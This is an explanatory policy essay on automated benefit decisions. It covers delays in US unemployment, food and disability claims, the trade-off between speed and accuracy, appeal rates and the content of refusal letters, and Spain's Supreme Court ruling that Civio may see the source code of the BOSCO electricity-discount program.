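This is a good answer to anyone who compares a machine with an ideal judge. It is also a reason to offer claimants a conversation earlier, while the state examiner is still deciding the claim, because most never get past that stage.

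But requiring a conversation can keep people from getting benefits. Food-benefit applicants must have an interview, which states often hold only during working hours, and Ho and colleagues note that people commonly cite it as the largest barrier to getting the benefit. A cleaner who loses a day's pay to attend might prefer to fill in a form. Many states waived the first interview during the pandemic. An agency could offer everyone a conversation and require one only when a file was unclear, although it would miss some people like Campbell, whose files seem clear but aren't.

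### Do automated decisions seem less fair?

Respect is hard to measure directly, so researchers often ask people how fair a decision seemed. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a study comparing automated decisions with human ones. People were more likely to think a decision fair if they got clear reasons specific to their case, whether a person or a machine had made it. Giving reasons also significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions.

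If this finding holds for benefit claims, part of what people dislike about automation is that nobody tells them why they lost, and an agency could fix that without returning the decision to an official. But a statistically significant narrowing can still be small. The finding also doesn't show how much a chance to appeal would matter, or how much the outcome would, since claimants who get their money may not care who decided.

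A researcher could find out by showing volunteers the same case and randomly varying four things:

- whether a person or a program decided it;
- whether the applicant won;
- whether the letter gave specific reasons;
- whether it offered an appeal to a person.

A researcher would need about 800 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often decisions by people and by programs seem fair. To have the same chance of detecting that giving reasons narrows that difference by ten points, she would need about 3,100, because she would be comparing two differences. She should also survey real applicants, because volunteers who only imagine a refusal lose nothing by it.

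Claimants may think a decision is fair even when it is wrong. Suppose a friendlier letter raises the share of refused claimants who think their decision fair from 40% to 60%, and the share who appeal drops from 40% to 30%. The letter has saved the people who no longer appeal months of trouble if their claims were hopeless, but if they were entitled to benefits, it has led them to accept losing money they were due. The agency would have to re-examine a sample of the claims of people who accepted their refusals to find out which had happened. Fluent explanations from a language model would increase the risk that people accept wrongful refusals.

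### What waiting costs

Just before the pandemic, states made about 90% of first unemployment payments within three weeks. According to Ho and colleagues, that share then fell to nearly 50% and didn't get back above 80% until 2023. Early in the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days.

They didn't get more careful decisions in exchange. The share of decisions that passed the federal quality review fell from over 80% to below 60%. Hiring more staff helped slowly, because experienced staff had to stop deciding claims to train the new hires. After California's agency hired more people, some tasks took two to five times as long.

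Food benefits also arrive late in ordinary times. Federal reviewers examined refusals and closures from 2023 and found that the state had acted late in 13% of them. That figure leaves out households that the state approved late, which went without the money while they waited.

An agency has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a disability benefit and all are entitled to it. A program decides their claims in a week and wrongly refuses 70 of them, while officials take 185 days and wrongly refuse 50. If 40% of those refused appeal and all of them win, 42 people are left without the benefit under the program, compared with 30 under the officials.

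The program saves the 1,000 claimants about 178,000 days of waiting in total, ignoring the appeals. If the 12 extra people who lose out would have drawn the benefit for ten years, they lose about 44,000 days of payments. A day of waiting and a day of lost payments aren't equally bad, because someone who waits and wins receives back pay, while the 12 never receive anything. The officials' slower decisions do less harm overall if a day's delay is less than about a quarter as bad as a day's benefit lost for good. That is plausible for a claimant with savings, but much less so for one who is about to lose her home.

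If the program could approve claims but not deny them, the agency could avoid most of this conflict. The 930 people whose claims it approved would get their money in a week, and only the other 70 would wait for an official. The example leaves out wrongful grants, which would limit how many claims the agency could safely approve this way.

### Disability waits after the staff cuts

The average wait for a first decision from the Social Security Administration fell from 229.5 days in the first seven months of fiscal 2024 to 194.7 days in the same months of fiscal 2026. Many people had expected longer waits because the agency was losing staff. Its full-time permanent staff fell by about 15%, from 56,645 in fiscal 2024 to 48,430 in April 2026, according to figures it sent to a senator.

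Kathleen Romig, who studies the agency at a Washington research centre, said such dramatic improvements after the cuts were hard to believe, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*. The waits for first decisions are less surprising than they look, because state employees make those decisions. The table's yearly figures come from the Social Security Administration's *FY 2023 Actual Performance*, its *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2024 Actuals* and the 2025 edition, and the latest numbers come from IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*.

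| Period | Average days to a first decision | First claims pending at the end | Hearings pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 218 | 1,128,000 | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | 231 | 1,178,000 | 262,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 226 | 885,000 | 281,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 185 | 911,000 | 358,000 |

Much of the improvement in 2025 came from a drop in applications. SSA received 88,000 more claims than it decided in fiscal 2024, but decided 256,000 more than it received in fiscal 2025. Of that 344,000-claim change, 212,000 came from fewer applications and 132,000 from more decisions.

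These totals don't show why fewer people applied. Researchers interviewed 52 people at 32 nonprofit organisations, who described some applicants giving up because of long waits and automated systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Chaos as 7,100 Sacked Workers Leave Disability Claims in Purgatory*. These interviews can't show how many gave up. But if even part of the drop came from sick people who couldn't get help with their forms, the shorter queue partly reflects harm that waiting times don't measure.

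The queue has also shifted toward hearings. When state offices decide claims faster, they refuse people faster too, and some of those people appeal. SSA received 14% more hearing requests in fiscal 2025 than the year before and completed 7% fewer hearings. By autumn 2026, 358,000 people were waiting for a hearing decision. At the pace of the year to July 2026, judges would need about 306 days to decide those cases, compared with about 240 days for the queue a year earlier. The average time to a hearing decision was still falling in April, but it counts only finished cases, so it may take a while to reflect the longer queue.

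### Faster medical records

An agency can also shorten waits by speeding up the work that comes before a decision. Hospitals and claimants have often waited months while someone requested, collected and faxed or posted medical records, according to MedCity News (2026). In February, the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that it was joining TEFCA, a national network for exchanging health records electronically under common rules.

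When a claimant's doctor or hospital is connected to the network, SSA can request and receive medical records electronically. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official as saying that complete records arrive "within seconds or minutes". An examiner then reads them and decides the claim as before. The network doesn't estimate whether the claimant is disabled, so few of the objections to automated decisions apply to it.

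Before the connection went live, SSA claimed that such exchanges could cut processing time by more than half in many cases. That is possible only where waiting for records takes up more than half of the processing time. If the wait for records takes 60 of 185 days and falls to almost nothing, the claimant saves about a third of the time. The network can't have caused most of the recent drop in waiting times, because SSA didn't expect to connect until early spring 2026. But the agency had been exchanging some records electronically since 2009.

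Like SSA's fast track, the network helps most when a claimant's medical evidence is easy to obtain. Other claimants may benefit if examiners spend the time they save on harder claims. An examiner who receives the warehouse worker's complete file in a minute may still need to phone him, because the file may not show how long he can stand.

### Who appeals, and what they need to know

Many people never appeal, so an agency that decides quickly cannot count on appeals to correct all its mistakes. Six in ten disability claimants give up when SSA refuses them, according to Allsup's *Top 10 Hearing Offices Have More Than 32,000 Combined Disability Claims Pending* (2026). Allsup sells representation to claimants and so has a reason to encourage appeals, but SSA's totals are roughly consistent with its figure. State offices completed 2.36 million first decisions in fiscal 2025, and SSA received 648,000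 requests for reconsideration. If 60% of those decisions were refusals, about 54% of the people refused did not appeal.

Applicants who reach a judge often win. Allsup puts the average success rate at 50%, and Chronicle Legal puts it at 57.6%. These rates don't show that half of the original refusals were mistakes, because people with strong claims may be more likely to persist, some applicants get sicker while they wait, and most bring a representative (82%, by Allsup's count) who may find new evidence.

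Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 40% of them appeal, and 60% of those who appeal win. Appeals then correct 240 of the mistakes. If better judging raised the win rate to 90%, appeals would correct 360. The agency could get the same result with the same judges by raising the share who appeal from 40% to 60%.

A better refusal letter is probably the cheapest way to do that. *Goldberg* requires notice with reasons, but a reason can be accurate and still useless. A letter that says only "your income is too high" gives the claimant nothing to check. To decide whether to appeal, she needs to know:

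- the amount the program used, the period it covered and where it came from;
- the limit that applied to her;
- which evidence would correct a mistake;
- the deadline, and whom to contact.

In the Robodebt example, a letter stating "we divided your yearly income of 26,000 dollars by 26 fortnights" would have let the woman see at once what had gone wrong, even if she knew nothing about software.

The letter also has to reach the claimant. In July, the Social Security Administration (2026) put 26 more kinds of hearing notice online, with optional email or text alerts, and said it would keep sending paper copies. One of the new online notices tells a claimant that SSA has added evidence after her hearing and gives her a chance to respond before the judge decides. These changes should help people who use their online accounts. But SSA also said hearing offices would no longer need to phone claimants.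 That call might have been the only chance for someone who struggles with official letters to ask what a notice meant.

Automation can make it easier to correct other cases after an appeal succeeds. If a faulty rule caused the mistake, the agency can fix the rule and rerun every case it affected, which is much harder when the cause is an official's bad habit. But someone has to recognise that the rule is at fault, and an appeal judge who sees one case at a time may not notice.

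### Spain's electricity discount

In Spain, the nonprofit Civio went to court so that it could look for such faults itself. The government gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and a computer program called BOSCO checks who qualifies. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or red flag without reasons, and the company must follow the result. An applicant who disagrees can complain to a consumer office.

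Civio said that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a consent that the rules didn't mention. It asked for the program's source code. In 2019, Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it keep the code secret. Two courts agreed that the ministry could keep it secret, partly because the ministry's technical expert warned that attackers could use the code to reach tax and social security data.

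Spain's Supreme Court reversed those decisions in September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*) and ruled that Civio should have access. The court accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, but held that a mere risk of unauthorised use didn't justify secrecy. It also recognised the security risks, and observed that designers can generally foresee them and strengthen a system against them.

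Its most important argument was about reasons, which Spanish law requires the government to give for its decisions, including automated ones. BOSCO doesn't display any, so the court said they were in the code, where programmers had translated the legal conditions into instructions. People therefore need to see the code to check whether it matches the law. The government had argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and the appeal court had accepted that judges could still review each decision. But that review gives little protection to a widow who has only a red flag to show the judges.

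Few applicants could read the code themselves, but one organisation that can may find a fault that affects thousands of them. It may not always need the code to find one. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* explains that the group exposed significant errors in 2019, six years before it won the right to see the program. Publishing the legal conditions, test cases and results might reveal many faults with less risk to security, but only someone who reads the code can tell whether it contains a condition that nobody thought to test.

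The code also can't reveal a mistake in one person's data. If an electricity company mistypes a widow's details, BOSCO may apply every rule correctly and still refuse her. She needs a letter that gives the condition she failed and the information the program used.
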